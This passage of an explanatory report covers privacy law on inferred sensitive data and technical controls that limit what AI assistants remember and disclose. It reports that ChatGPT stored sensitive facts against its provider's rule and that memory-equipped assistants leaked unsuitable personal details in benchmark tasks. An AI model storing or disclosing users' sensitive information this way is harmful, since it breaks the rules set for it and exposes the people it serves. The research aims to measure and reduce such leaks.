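The first, C-184/20 (2022), concerned the head of a publicly funded organisation in Lithuania. National law required him to declare his private interests, and an ethics commission would have published much of the declaration online, including the name of his spouse or partner. Readers can usually deduce from a partner's name whether someone is gay or straight. The Court held that this was enough to bring the publication under Article 9, although a name is not itself a special category of data.

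C-252/21 (2023) arose after Germany's competition authority forbade Meta from combining people's Facebook accounts with records of their visits to other websites and apps unless they consented. Some of those sites were for gay dating, political parties or health. The Court held that collecting such records falls under Article 9 if they can reveal sensitive information about the user or anyone else, even if the information is wrong or Meta was not trying to learn it. Visiting a site does not make the visit public. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, Article 9's prohibition applies to the whole set.

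C-21/23 (2024) began when a German pharmacist sued a competitor for selling medicines on Amazon without customers' explicit consent to the use of their health data. Only pharmacies could sell the medicines, but customers needed no prescription and might have been buying them for somebody else. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, thought the link between such an order and anyone's health was too uncertain. The Court disagreed and held that the names, addresses and order details were health data, because the link needed only a certain degree of probability.

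Under settled EU law, a deduction can make ordinary data sensitive, and Article 9 of the GDPR applies even if the deduction is wrong or the motive is innocent. The Court of Justice has not said how probable the deduction must be.

### A preference for halal food

Suppose a user named Karim asks his assistant three times for a halal restaurant, and it stores "prefers halal restaurants". The note is personal data, and by the Court's reasoning it very probably reveals a religious belief. The company could not avoid this conclusion by arguing that Karim may be choosing restaurants for a colleague, because the pharmacy's customers might also have been buying for others.

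Weaker proxies are harder to judge. Suppose 6% of an assistant's users are Muslim, and 60% of Muslims and 1% of others ask for halal restaurants. A note that a user asked for halal restaurants would then imply a 79% chance that the user is Muslim. If 85% of Muslims and 10% of others avoid pork, a note that a user avoids pork would imply a 35% chance. The Court's wording could cover both notes. Read as broadly as possible, it could also cover the notes about soap and loose clothes in the earlier pregnancy example, and a company would then need explicit consent to remember almost anything.

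One way to avoid that result is to classify data by how the company uses it. On this view, "avoids pork" is an ordinary preference while the assistant uses it to pick restaurants, and becomes sensitive when the assistant uses it to guess a religion. This approach is more practical, but hard to reconcile with the Court's statement that the company's aim does not matter.

If the halal note falls under Article 9, the company needs Karim's explicit consent to keep it. When he asked for a restaurant, he was clearly asking for a search, but it is doubtful that he also agreed to a lasting record. The ruling on mixed data is another reason for the company to store such notes separately from the rest of his user model.

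### What users can demand

The GDPR gives users several rights over inferences, most of which are awkward to use.

| Rule | What it provides | Difficulty with an assistant's inferences |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | The company must specify its purposes and may not reuse data in an incompatible way | A purpose such as "personalisation" is too vague to compare with a new use |
| Access | The user can get a copy of her data, including inferences | She has to ask, and may not know what to look for |
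| Correction | The company must correct inaccurate data | A prediction or a probability is hard to prove wrong |
| Objection | The user can object to profiling based on the company's legitimate interests | The company may continue if it has compelling grounds, except in direct marketing |
| Automated decisions | The user can contest decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | Choosing a hotel is too minor to qualify |

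To decide whether a new use of data is compatible with the original one, the company must consider the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for the user and any safeguards. Under this test, the company could easily justify using the data to move Hanna's meetings to the afternoon, but almost certainly not to sell her sleeping pills.

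On the same day as the pharmacy case, the Court applied a related limit in a case that the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta. Schrems had received advertisements aimed at gay men, although he had not mentioned his orientation on his profile. He had once mentioned it at a public event. The Court ruled that this remark did not entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation, and that a platform may not use all the data it holds for targeted advertising without limits on time or type. A company that uses years of conversations with an assistant to target advertisements would face the same objection.

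The right to object is strongest against advertising. Tanya O'Carroll, a British campaigner, sued Meta after Facebook showed her baby-related advertisements before she had told people she was pregnant. Meta settled in March 2025 and agreed to stop using her data to target advertisements at her. A settlement sets no precedent, but the UK regulator had supported her view that targeted advertising counts as direct marketing, to which people have an absolute right to object.

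### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. An earlier draft would have removed most protection for inferences. According to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, the draft limited the special categories to data that "directly reveals" a sensitive fact, so "I am Muslim" would have remained protected but a pattern of visits to a health clinic would not. Karim's note would also have lost its protection. The Commission dropped this change before publishing the proposal. Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, told reporters she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

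The published proposal contains a new exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remain in an AI system even though the developer did not intend to process them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argues that the exception would weaken protection for both explicit and inferred sensitive data, particularly in large and opaque systems.

The exception would hardly apply to an assistant's memory if the governments' wording is adopted. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May, states that the exception does not cover sensitive data collected through prompts while a system is in use, or data that the company needs for its purpose. Developers would have to erase the sensitive data they find. If erasure were impossible or manifestly disproportionate, they would have to stop the system from using the data in its outputs. The exception is thus aimed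 at sensitive data left over from training, unlike Karim's note, which comes from a prompt and is kept so that the assistant can use it.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus in *Digital rulebook* on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. The Commission had wanted data to stop counting as personal for any company that could not itself identify the person. That might have let an advertiser trade in profiles labelled only with a code.

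The most disputed part of the Council's position is a new article on legitimate interest. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that it would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on that basis, without consent. Many already do so, but their legal position is uncertain. In *AI*, noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, calls the change a "digital expropriation" and predicts that companies could use decades of old data almost without restriction. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, notes that the right to object would remain. The article might well settle the legal basis for ordinary inferences, such as Hanna's taste for quiet. It would not by itself permit sensitive ones, because those also need a separate exception under Article 9.

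The Commission also wants to let companies refuse access requests from people who "abuse" the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might use this ground to refuse the kind of request that made Dash and colleagues' study of ChatGPT's memories possible. The European Trade Union Institute warns in a study, described on netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus*, that the package would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers have used access requests in labour disputes. The EU's data protection authorities think the test should be whether the person making the request has an abusive intention, according to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The Council's May text adopts that test.

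None of this is law as of December 2026, although a separate part of the package, on the AI Act, took effect in July. Tar (2026) reported in June, in *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*, that the European Parliament's civil liberties committee would delete several of the proposed relaxations. Members have tabled over 1,000 amendments on privacy, which noyb's *Ranking* analyses. The Parliament cannot begin negotiating with the Council until it agrees its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Until those negotiations finish, the Court's three rulings apply in full.

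### California

American privacy law is narrower than the GDPR but sometimes more explicit about inferences. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which applies to larger businesses, defines personal information to include any inference a business draws from personal data "to create a profile about a consumer" reflecting her preferences, characteristics, behaviour or attitudes. ChatGPT's stored note "User likes Nirvana" fits this description well.

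In March 2022 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued a formal opinion that people who ask a business for their data are entitled to the inferences it has generated about them internally. The right covers inferences from any source, including public records and data the business bought. It does not cover deductions that aren't used to create a profile, such as a full postcode that a business works out to deliver a parcel and does not use to predict anything about the customer. A business may keep its algorithms secret, but it must justify withholding an inference as a trade secret. Courts give the attorney general's opinions weight but are not bound by them.

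Californians can also ask a business to correct inaccurate information. The right to delete covers only information collected "from the consumer", which arguably excludes what the business inferred. Hanna might be able to see and correct a note about her sleep but not require the business to delete it.

The CCPA lets people limit a business's use of their sensitive information, such as data on health or religion, to what an average consumer would expect of the service. This right applies only if the business aims to infer characteristics about the person. An assistant that uses a user's remark about a "rough night" only to move a meeting might therefore be exempt, while one that uses the remark to build a health profile would not be.

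Regulations in force since January 2026 require businesses to write risk assessments for certain activities, including processing sensitive information. They also require an assessment for using automated systems to infer such things as health, economic situation or personal preferences, but only when the business systematically observes people as employees, students or applicants, or bases the inferences on their presence in a sensitive place such as a clinic. This second requirement doesn't cover most inferences that a personal assistant draws about ordinary preferences.

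California has penalised a company over an inference from reading habits. Healthline, a health information website, had shared the titles of articles people read with advertisers, including one for people newly diagnosed with HIV. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $1.55 million and to stop sharing titles that suggest a diagnosis. The state attorney general's office argued that readers would not expect this use, and relied on the California Consumer Privacy Act's purpose limitation rule and its opt-out rules.

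### Health and religion in other American laws

Washington State's My Health My Data Act (2023) expressly protects health information that a company derives from other data, including "proxy, derivative, inferred, or emergent data". Companies need consent to collect it unless they need it for a product or service the person requested, and people can sue over violations. The state attorney general's guidance gives the example of a retailer that calculates a pregnancy score from ordinary purchases. The score is health data, but the purchases are not if the retailer never uses them to identify anyone's health.

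Washington and the Court of Justice thus answer Nissenbaum's question about toiletries differently. Under Washington's law, a record becomes sensitive when a company uses it to draw a conclusion about health, whereas in the EU it can be enough that someone could draw that conclusion. A company can comply with the Washington rule without treating every shopping list as a medical record. But the rule gives less protection when someone else receives the information and draws the conclusion, as the recipients of the assistants' messages did in the study by Huang and colleagues.

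Colorado's privacy rules generally require a company to get consent for "sensitive data inferences." The rules give the example of using location data that shows a visit to a mosque to infer that someone is Muslim. For people over 13, the company doesn't need consent if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer, it doesn't share the inference or use it for anything else, and it deletes the inference and the underlying data within 24 hours. An assistant could therefore infer a user's religion from a dinner request and use it to find a restaurant tonight, but would need consent to remember it next month.

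At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In January 2024 it took action against InMarket, a data company that had sorted people into groups such as "Christian church goers" and "wealthy and not healthy", partly based on their movements. Its order bars products that categorise or target people based on sensitive location data. A year later the FTC finalised an order against Gravy Analytics, which it accused of unfairly selling inferences about people's health decisions, political activities and religious views. Gravy had to delete its historical location data and the products it had built from that data.

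These orders bind only the companies named in them, and the commissioners disagreed about the legal theory behind them. Andrew Ferguson, who became FTC chair in January 2025, supported the charges that Gravy had sold location data without proper consent but dissented from the charge about inferring sensitive characteristics. He thought the company's wrong was how it obtained and sold the data, not that it sorted people into categories. His position resembles Mainz's Inference Principle, and it makes the Gravy order an uncertain guide to how the FTC would treat an assistant that makes inferences from messages its user willingly sent.

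### The UK regulator on guesses and agents

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, but the three rulings on indirect disclosure came later and do not bind British courts. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) takes a more practical approach in its guidance, which says that a possible inference or an educated guess does not by itself make information special category data. The information does fall into that category if an organisation deliberately makes such an inference, or treats someone differently because of it, however unsure the organisation is. A list of surnames is therefore ordinary personal data unless an organisation uses it to make such an inference, for example by guessing people's religion.

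For Karim, this would mean the assistant's note about restaurants might be ordinary data until the company used it to guess his beliefs, although "halal" is close to a plain statement of them.

The ICO published a report on AI agents in January 2026 that sets out early thinking and is not formal guidance. The ICO warns that companies may define an agent's purposes too broadly to allow open-ended tasks, and that agents may process more information than a task needs. It also identifies two other risks, the unintended use or inference of special category data and the concentration of personal information in a single assistant. The ICO says that existing law applies and that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do. The report does not explain in detail how a company should handle a note like Karim's.

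### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that European law protects the data used in an analysis much better than the conclusions drawn from it. They described inferences as "economy class" personal data. People can find out what data a company holds about them and correct a wrong address, but data protection law offers little help if the company draws a damaging conclusion from a correct one. They relied on *YS* and *Nowak*, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that data protection law is not generally meant for checking whether an assessment was sound.

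Their proposed right would cover high-risk inferences. These are inferences that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, or that are hard to verify, such as predictions and opinions, and feed into important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to justify three things:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision;
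3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

After the inference is made, the person could challenge it as unreasonable, for example by providing more information, and so contest a decision based on it.

In Hanna's case, the company would have to explain why it is acceptable to draw a conclusion about her health from a remark she made to move a meeting. It would also have to show why an assistant that arranges meetings needs to know about a sleep disorder rather than a preference for afternoons, and how often people who mention a rough night have such a disorder. It probably could not justify storing the diagnosis, but it could justify storing the preference. Challenging the inference afterwards would help her less, because she could hardly disprove a sleep disorder without discussing her sleep.

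An accurate inference could still fail the test. But someone has to decide which inferences are "acceptable", and that decision is open to the same disputes as the norms of a context.

Justifying inferences has become harder in practice since 2019, when Wachter and Mittelstadt had in mind companies that choose in advance what to predict, such as a credit score. Nobody can list a language model's conclusions beforehand, so a company could realistically justify only categories of inference, such as conclusions about health drawn from calendar requests. That would still be useful, because the company can test each category on volunteers and publish the error rates.

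Companies may object that a justification would expose trade secrets. The Court of Justice weakened this objection in February 2025. An Austrian phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had used their data, but not to the algorithm itself. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. Disclosing error rates would reveal even less about a company's method than such an explanation.

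Free speech is a bigger obstacle in the United States. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted selling records of doctors' prescriptions and using them to market drugs. The majority described creating and disseminating information as speech. A company could argue by analogy that the government may not make it justify an inference before drawing it. This argument is strongest for journalists and researchers, who often have to infer what powerful people would rather hide. It is weaker for a private memory that communicates nothing to the public. Vermont's law also singled out particular speakers and messages, which a general rule on high-risk inferences need not do. American courts have not decided how far *Sorrell* protects an AI system's inferences.

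Neither the GDPR nor the proposed Digital Omnibus contains a general requirement that a company show an inference is reasonable before drawing it. Parts of such a requirement already exist in the duties to keep data accurate and to explain automated decisions.

### Questions about assistants that remain open

None of the Court's three rulings on sensitive inferences involved an AI assistant. No court appears to have decided yet whether Article 9 covers an assistant's memory that contains only proxies for sensitive data.

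It is also unclear how the law treats a conclusion that exists only in a model's activations, such as a user's likely ethnicity. If the conclusion changes the model's answers, this looks like profiling, since the system evaluates a person automatically and acts on the result. But a company could not easily give the user a copy of the inference or correct it. The EU's AI Act prohibits systems that infer race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, such as faces, but the ban does not cover inferences from text.

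When an assistant messages other people, it can be unclear who is responsible for what it discloses. If Paula's assistant asks a hotel for a refrigerator for her insulin, the message discloses health data by any reading of the Court's rulings. The GDPR exempts people who handle data for purely personal purposes, so it often would not apply to Paula. The company that runs the assistant would not be exempt in the same way, but it could argue that it only followed her instructions. A regulator would then have to decide who chose to mention the insulin, since Paula had asked only for a reply to the coordinator.

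## Which limits can be built into an assistant?

The developer of Paula's assistant can do the most to keep the insulin out of her message, whoever the law holds responsible for it. Developers can limit an inference when the assistant forms it, stores it, or uses or shares it. Researchers have tested controls at each of these points, mostly on invented users.

### Filtering what the assistant observes

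The General User Model audits each observation before inferring anything from it, a step Shaikh and colleagues based on contextual integrity. The audit first searches the stored propositions for signs of what the user normally shares. In their example, a professor types his bank password into a website, and the search finds that he is careful with login details and discusses money only with his spouse. A language model then answers five questions: whether the user is disclosing anything new, what type of data it is, whom it concerns, who would receive it, and whether the system should have it. In this case the last answer is no, so the audit discards the observation.

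The 18 participants in the email test could flag any proposition that violated their privacy preferences, and they flagged 7 of 180, or about 4%. A participant who flagged two was surprised that the system named friends, and one who flagged three complained about a proposition drawn from a phishing email. At the same rate, a profile with 411 inferences, the average in the chat-history study, would contain about 16 that its owner objected to. Shaikh and colleagues did not compare the system with a version that had no audit, so the test does not show how many objectionable propositions the audit prevented or how much useful material it removed.

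The audit screens observations but not the conclusions later drawn from them. It can block a bank password, but it would probably let through Hanna's request to move a meeting, because that is ordinary office business. The audit also needs a user model, including a note on whom the professor talks to about money.

An assistant can avoid some inferences by asking. Shaikh and colleagues consider this too limiting, because the system learns only while the user is talking to it. For health and similar subjects, that limit is an advantage. The assistant could ask Hanna whether she wants to avoid early meetings, and she could say yes without giving a reason. Her answer would still be a proxy for poor sleep, but she would have chosen to give it, and the assistant would not need to guess the cause. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) say in *HEAMS*, a benchmark for memory systems, that a system should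 ask before storing or recalling something whenever the user's rules require it, but their benchmark does not yet test this.

### Warnings, rewording and providers' rules

Dash and colleagues built the Attribution Shield, a prototype that works on the user's side. It predicts what ChatGPT would store from a message, warns the user if the prediction is sensitive, and suggests a less personal wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The Shield uses open models that learned from examples in five people's donated chat histories.

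Dash and colleagues tested the rewording on about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged the new version less personal than the original in 94% of cases for a fine-tuned model, and in all cases for a model given only examples in its instructions. Two of the researchers found that ChatGPT's answer remained useful 87% and 91% of the time. The privacy test is easy to pass, since the new wording only has to be less personal than the original, and it doesn't show that ChatGPT would store less. A question about quitting cannabis still suggests something about the person asking, and a user who wants to understand her own blood test has to give the result.

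The Shield also has to make the sensitive inference to warn about it, so such a tool protects a user only if she trusts whoever runs it. When the researchers had their models write a memory for every message, rather than only for those ChatGPT had selected, the share containing personal data rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%.

Providers also publish rules about what their assistants may store, but ChatGPT did not reliably follow OpenAI's rule against storing sensitive facts unless the user asks. Roughly 140 of the memories that Dash and colleagues studied fell into specially protected categories. Users made only 84 explicit requests to store something, so even if all of them had concerned such facts, about 60 memories would have broken the rule.

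A separate program can enforce such a rule better. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues gave their prototype memory system, MilaMem, 96 facts in twelve categories and a series of rules such as "Do not retain the user's health information." Each rule forbade eight facts and allowed the other 88. Without enforcement, MilaMem recalled every fact. When a second language model screened each fact before storage, MilaMem recalled at most 16% of the forbidden facts, or about one of the eight, but it also lost about 14 of the 88 permitted facts. Each fact in the test belongs to a single category, so the result is little evidence of how screening would handle proxies such as a taste for halal restaurants, which concerns both food and religion.

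### Correcting and deleting what the assistant keeps

Users can correct a memory only if they can find it. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues asked assistants with five different memory systems what they remembered about a topic, and scored the answers for completeness, accuracy and whether they gave the source. The best system scored 84% and the worst 66%.

The researchers then asked each assistant to forget one fact and change another. They asked it the same questions before and after, so that no system got credit for forgetting something it had never stored. MilaMem carried out 47% of the deletions, a system called Letta 19%, and the other three none. All five systems made fewer than 4% of the changes. The changes were hard partly because the assistant also had to update other facts that depended on the changed one. An assistant faces the same difficulty when Hanna corrects a wrong guess about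 her sleep, because it may have drawn further conclusions from that guess.

Some of these failures come from the test's standard interface. One of the systems, Mem0, can delete a record by its number, but the interface did not offer that option. A delete button on a settings page may therefore work better than a request in conversation. Even MilaMem's successful deletions only hid records from search, and the text stayed in a log.

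If Hanna deletes the Lyon trip, the assistant might keep its conclusion that she likes quiet. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) describes a design that prevents this. The assistant records the sources of every conclusion and stops using the conclusion as soon as the user withdraws any of them. It could still reach the same conclusion from the Turin booking and the restaurant. To prevent that, it would have to keep a record that Hanna had rejected the conclusion, and that record would also reveal something about her.

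### Expiry and separate compartments

Some memories should fade by themselves. When the General User Model searches its propositions, it multiplies each one's relevance score by

exp(−2α × age)

where the age is in days and α is a number between 0 and 1 for how quickly that proposition goes out of date. At α = 0.1, a proposition keeps a quarter of its weight after a week and a four-hundredth after 30 days. But it stays on disk, so this is a ranking rule and not a deletion date. There is little evidence on real expiry dates. HEAMS, for example, tests rules about subjects but not time limits.

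Any time limit on stored data should apply to conclusions as well as to the evidence for them. If the assistant deletes a user's remark "rough night again" after a month but keeps its guess that she "may have a sleep disorder", she is worse off than before, because she can no longer see how weak the evidence was.

Another approach is to separate memories by the part of the user's life they concern. Hannoon and colleagues had a language model sort memories into eleven categories, such as health, finance and employment, and present them under headings instead of in one list. In the best version, the sorting model could add its own categories. On PersistBench, this reduced the share of questions on which irrelevant memories affected the answer by an average of 8.8 percentage points, from about 56%. Failures to use a relevant memory also fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%.

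The improvement is modest because the answering model still receives every memory, and the headings only make the irrelevant ones easier to ignore. Hannoon and colleagues found that the method can fail when a memory belongs to several categories, or belongs to one but is closely connected to another.

### Processing on the user's device

Shaikh and colleagues want people to own their user models and eventually run them on their own devices. In their studies, the models were still too large for that, so the research team ran them on its own servers. With local processing, the company no longer gets a copy of an inference, but the assistant still makes the inference and can still put it in a letter to a hotel.

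Running the model on the device also leaves data there that a search could recover. In *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology studied Android apps that run a language model entirely on the phone. They were developing a tool for criminal investigators. In the first app they examined, deleting a chat left no trace of it in the phone's storage, but the text and the model's internal record of the conversation stayed in working memory until a new conversation overwrote them.

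Pressing "delete" in a private, offline app does not necessarily erase the conversation. Xu and colleagues tested 60 combinations of ten apps, three models and different settings. They recovered all the text the model could still use when replying, and about a third of the older text. They could also load the recovered text into a new session and question the model about the deleted chat, so an investigator could draw conclusions about a user that the original assistant never drew. The method requires a copy of the phone's memory made while the app is running, so it threatens far fewer people than a company's archive of everyone's chats would.

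### Recalling only what the task needs

HEAMS also tests what assistants disclose when they write to other people. The assistant must complete 729 writing tasks and has a store of invented personal facts, only some of which suit the message. In one version of MilaMem, a language model checks each memory the search returns. The model passes on sensitive information only when the task clearly needs it, and withholds anything it is unsure about.

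| Memory system | Unsuitable details revealed | Tasks with a leak | Helpful answers | Helpful answers without a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.2% | 2.9% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 53.3% | 71.7% | 94.8% | 26.8% |
| MilaMem | 35.3% | 57.6% | 74.9% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem with the need-only rule | 16.7% | 31.8% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

The rule halved the leaks and lowered helpfulness by about five points. The last column is the most useful for choosing a system, and there an assistant with no memory did better than every system without the rule. With the rule, MilaMem did best, though it still leaked something in almost a third of the tasks. The results come from single runs with one assistant model, and GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model, judged the answers.

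The rule can only pass on or withhold a whole memory. MilaMem stores messages as the user wrote them, so Hanna's request to move a meeting and her remark about the night would form one memory. If a task requires the request, the assistant also gets the remark. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues suggest that later versions could remove part of a memory or replace that part with something vaguer. That would suit Paula's request for a refrigerator.

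### Matching memories to an audience

Liu takes the decision away from the language model. Each memory carries a list of the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. The assistant may use the memory in a later conversation only if

V ⊆ A

where V is the set of people who can see the current conversation, A is the set on the memory's list, and ⊆ means that everyone in V is also in A. If Hanna, Alice and Bob discuss a project together, the assistant can bring it up later with Bob alone. It cannot tell Bob what Hanna said to Alice. When the program cannot identify everyone in the conversation, it allows only public information.

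An assistant can store, with each memory, a list of the people it may discuss that memory with. If it draws a conclusion from several memories, it may discuss the conclusion only with people who are on all of their lists. In a story told by Gavison, a priest at a party says that the first person whose confession he heard admitted to a murder. A guest then arrives and says that he was the first person to confess to the priest. An assistant that followed this rule could discuss the guest's crime only with people who had heard both remarks.

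Liu tested the rule on 10,000 invented histories of conversations among several people. In 200,000 cases, the assistant's model never received a forbidden memory, whereas an ordinary search by relevance supplied at least one in 82% of cases. A program compares lists of names before the model reads anything, so the test mainly confirms that the software applies the rule correctly. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026), an earlier paper on the same rule, acknowledges that such a result holds by construction. A more informative result is that the assistant also found more of what the participants were entitled to hear, since forbidden memories no longer crowded out permitted ones. Its recall among the top five search results was 30 percentage points higher.

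The rule is very strict for a personal assistant. Hanna tells her assistant most things in private, so the access list for those memories contains only her name. The assistant could not even tell a hotel that she likes quiet rooms until she gave permission for that one memory. In return, the model doesn't receive her remark about the rough night when it writes to the hotel, so it cannot hint at it. The permitted preference can still be a proxy for something private.

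The rule also does not depend on whether a fact suits the occasion. If Hanna once told her manager about an illness, the assistant could mention it in every later conversation with him. Liu treats norms about what suits an occasion as outside the design. The design also depends on identifying the participants correctly.

### Checking a message before it leaves

A developer can instead have a model judge each disclosure against the norms of its context. Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2025) tried this on web forms in *Privacy Awareness for Information-Sharing Assistants*. Eight people judged which of 51 kinds of personal information were needed on each of 14 types of form. One model, the supervisor, then decided which fields to fill, and a second model saw and filled only those. In the most elaborate version, the supervisor first wrote out who was sending what to whom, and under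 which norms.

An earlier version of the paper, *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (2024), gives results for Google's Gemini Ultra. A single model instructed to withhold inappropriate information filled in 21% of the fields it should have left blank. With the elaborate supervisor, this fell to 1%, and the share of necessary fields filled correctly rose from 79% to 86%. The supervisor could also ask the user. For nearly a third of the pairings of form and information, the eight people had not settled whether the information was necessary, so asking was often the right choice.

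A form divides information into labelled fields, which makes it easier to check than an email. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, which handles free text. Before an agent acts, PrivacyChecker has the model list each flow of information by the five parameters of contextual integrity, decide whether to allow it, and give a reason. This cut GPT-4o's leak rate from 33% to 8% on the PrivacyLens benchmark. In a live version, where OpenAI's o3 used working email and note-taking tools, leaks fell from 24.3% to 6.7% in tasks with two tools, but only from 28.6% to 16.7% in tasks with three.

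PrivacyChecker checks information flows one at a time, so it could still approve mentioning both Paula's refrigerator and her low-sugar breakfast. A stronger check would have a model read the finished message as a stranger would and try to infer the sender's secrets, as the simulated recipient in InferPriv does.

### Training the model to leave things out

Checks at the time of use can make a model too cautious. When Microsoft had the small model Mistral 7B reason about disclosure norms before answering, leaks on PrivacyLens fell from 47.9% to 28.8%, but helpfulness also fell, from 1.78 to 1.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Training that rewarded the model for completing the task and penalised it for inappropriate disclosures raised helpfulness to 1.84, with leaks at 31.1%.

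*It Takes Two* (2026) presents a training method called SelfCI and begins with a definition of the ideal:

π(reply | A, D, task) = π(reply | A, task)

Here π is the probability that the model writes a given reply, A is the information the task needs, and D is everything else the model has about the user. The equation requires every possible reply to be just as likely with D as without it. This condition, inspired by differential privacy, is stronger than a ban on stating D. If the model met it exactly, its replies would reveal nothing about D beyond what A already reveals, which would also prevent much inferential leakage.

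SelfCI approximates this ideal by having the model teach itself. The training examples label each fact as needed or not, and the model writes a reason for each label. One copy of the model then gets the reasons for using the needed facts, and another gets the reasons for leaving out the rest. The model in training gets neither and learns to imitate both copies at once. Before rescaling, its target for each next word is the square root of the product of the two copies' probabilities. A word to which the copies give 64% and 1% scores 0.08, while a word to which both give 25% scores 0.25. The model therefore learns to favor words that are reasonably likely under both copies.

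After 48 tasks on CIMemories, a version of Qwen3 with four billion parameters had inappropriately revealed about 26% of the facts at least once. With SelfCI training, the figure stayed below 5%. On PrivacyLens, where the trained model acted as an agent with tools, leaks fell only from 57% to 47%, with no loss of helpfulness. On new examples of the kind it had trained on, the model included everything necessary and nothing inappropriate 55% of the time, up from 36%. The method depends on invented examples with clear labels, and the researchers tried it only on small models. They also checked only final replies, so a model could still expose a fact in its written reasoning or in a request to another program.

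### The controls compared

| Stage | Control | Evidence | Cost to usefulness | Does it address inferential leakage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming | Audit of observations | Users objected to 7 of 180 propositions; no comparison without the audit | Not measured | Hardly, since ordinary observations pass |
| Forming | Asking the user | No benchmark yet | Interruptions | Partly, since the answer can be a proxy |
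| Forming | Attribution Shield | Less personal wording for 94% to 100% of about 36 messages | About a tenth of answers less useful | Hardly, since the topic remains |
| Storing | Enforced ban on a subject | Forbidden facts recalled: at most 16% | 16% of permitted facts lost | Hardly, since proxies remain |
| Storing | Deletion on request | Worked 0% to 47% of the time | Not measured | Only if conclusions and proxies go too |
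| Storing | Grouping by part of life | Intrusions down 8.8 points from 56% | None found | Not tested; some memories span groups |
| Storing | Processing on the device | Deleted chats recoverable from working memory | Smaller models | No, for messages to others |
| Using | Need-only recall | Details leaked: 35.3% to 16.7% | Helpful answers: 74.9% to 70.1% | Partly, but not tested |
| Using | Audience matching | No forbidden memory in 200,000 cases | Permission for each new audience | Yes for withheld memories, no for permitted proxies |
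| Sending | PrivacyChecker | GPT-4o's leaks: 33% to 8% | Little, according to Microsoft | Hardly, since it judges flows singly |
| Sending | SelfCI training | Violations: about 26% to below 5% | Small | In principle, but not tested |

None of these tests measured what a recipient who had not seen the memories could guess from a message, so the last column is based on how each control works. Controls that keep a memory from the model while it writes are the most promising, because the model cannot hint at something it has not read.

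A developer could combine several controls. Need-only recall let through 47% of the details that MilaMem otherwise leaked, and PrivacyChecker let through 25% of GPT-4o's leaks. If their mistakes were independent, 12% would get past both. The true figure would probably be higher, because both rely on a language model to classify what is appropriate and would tend to miss the same details. Audience matching compares lists of names, so its mistakes would have different causes, and adding it to either control would help more than adding the other one.
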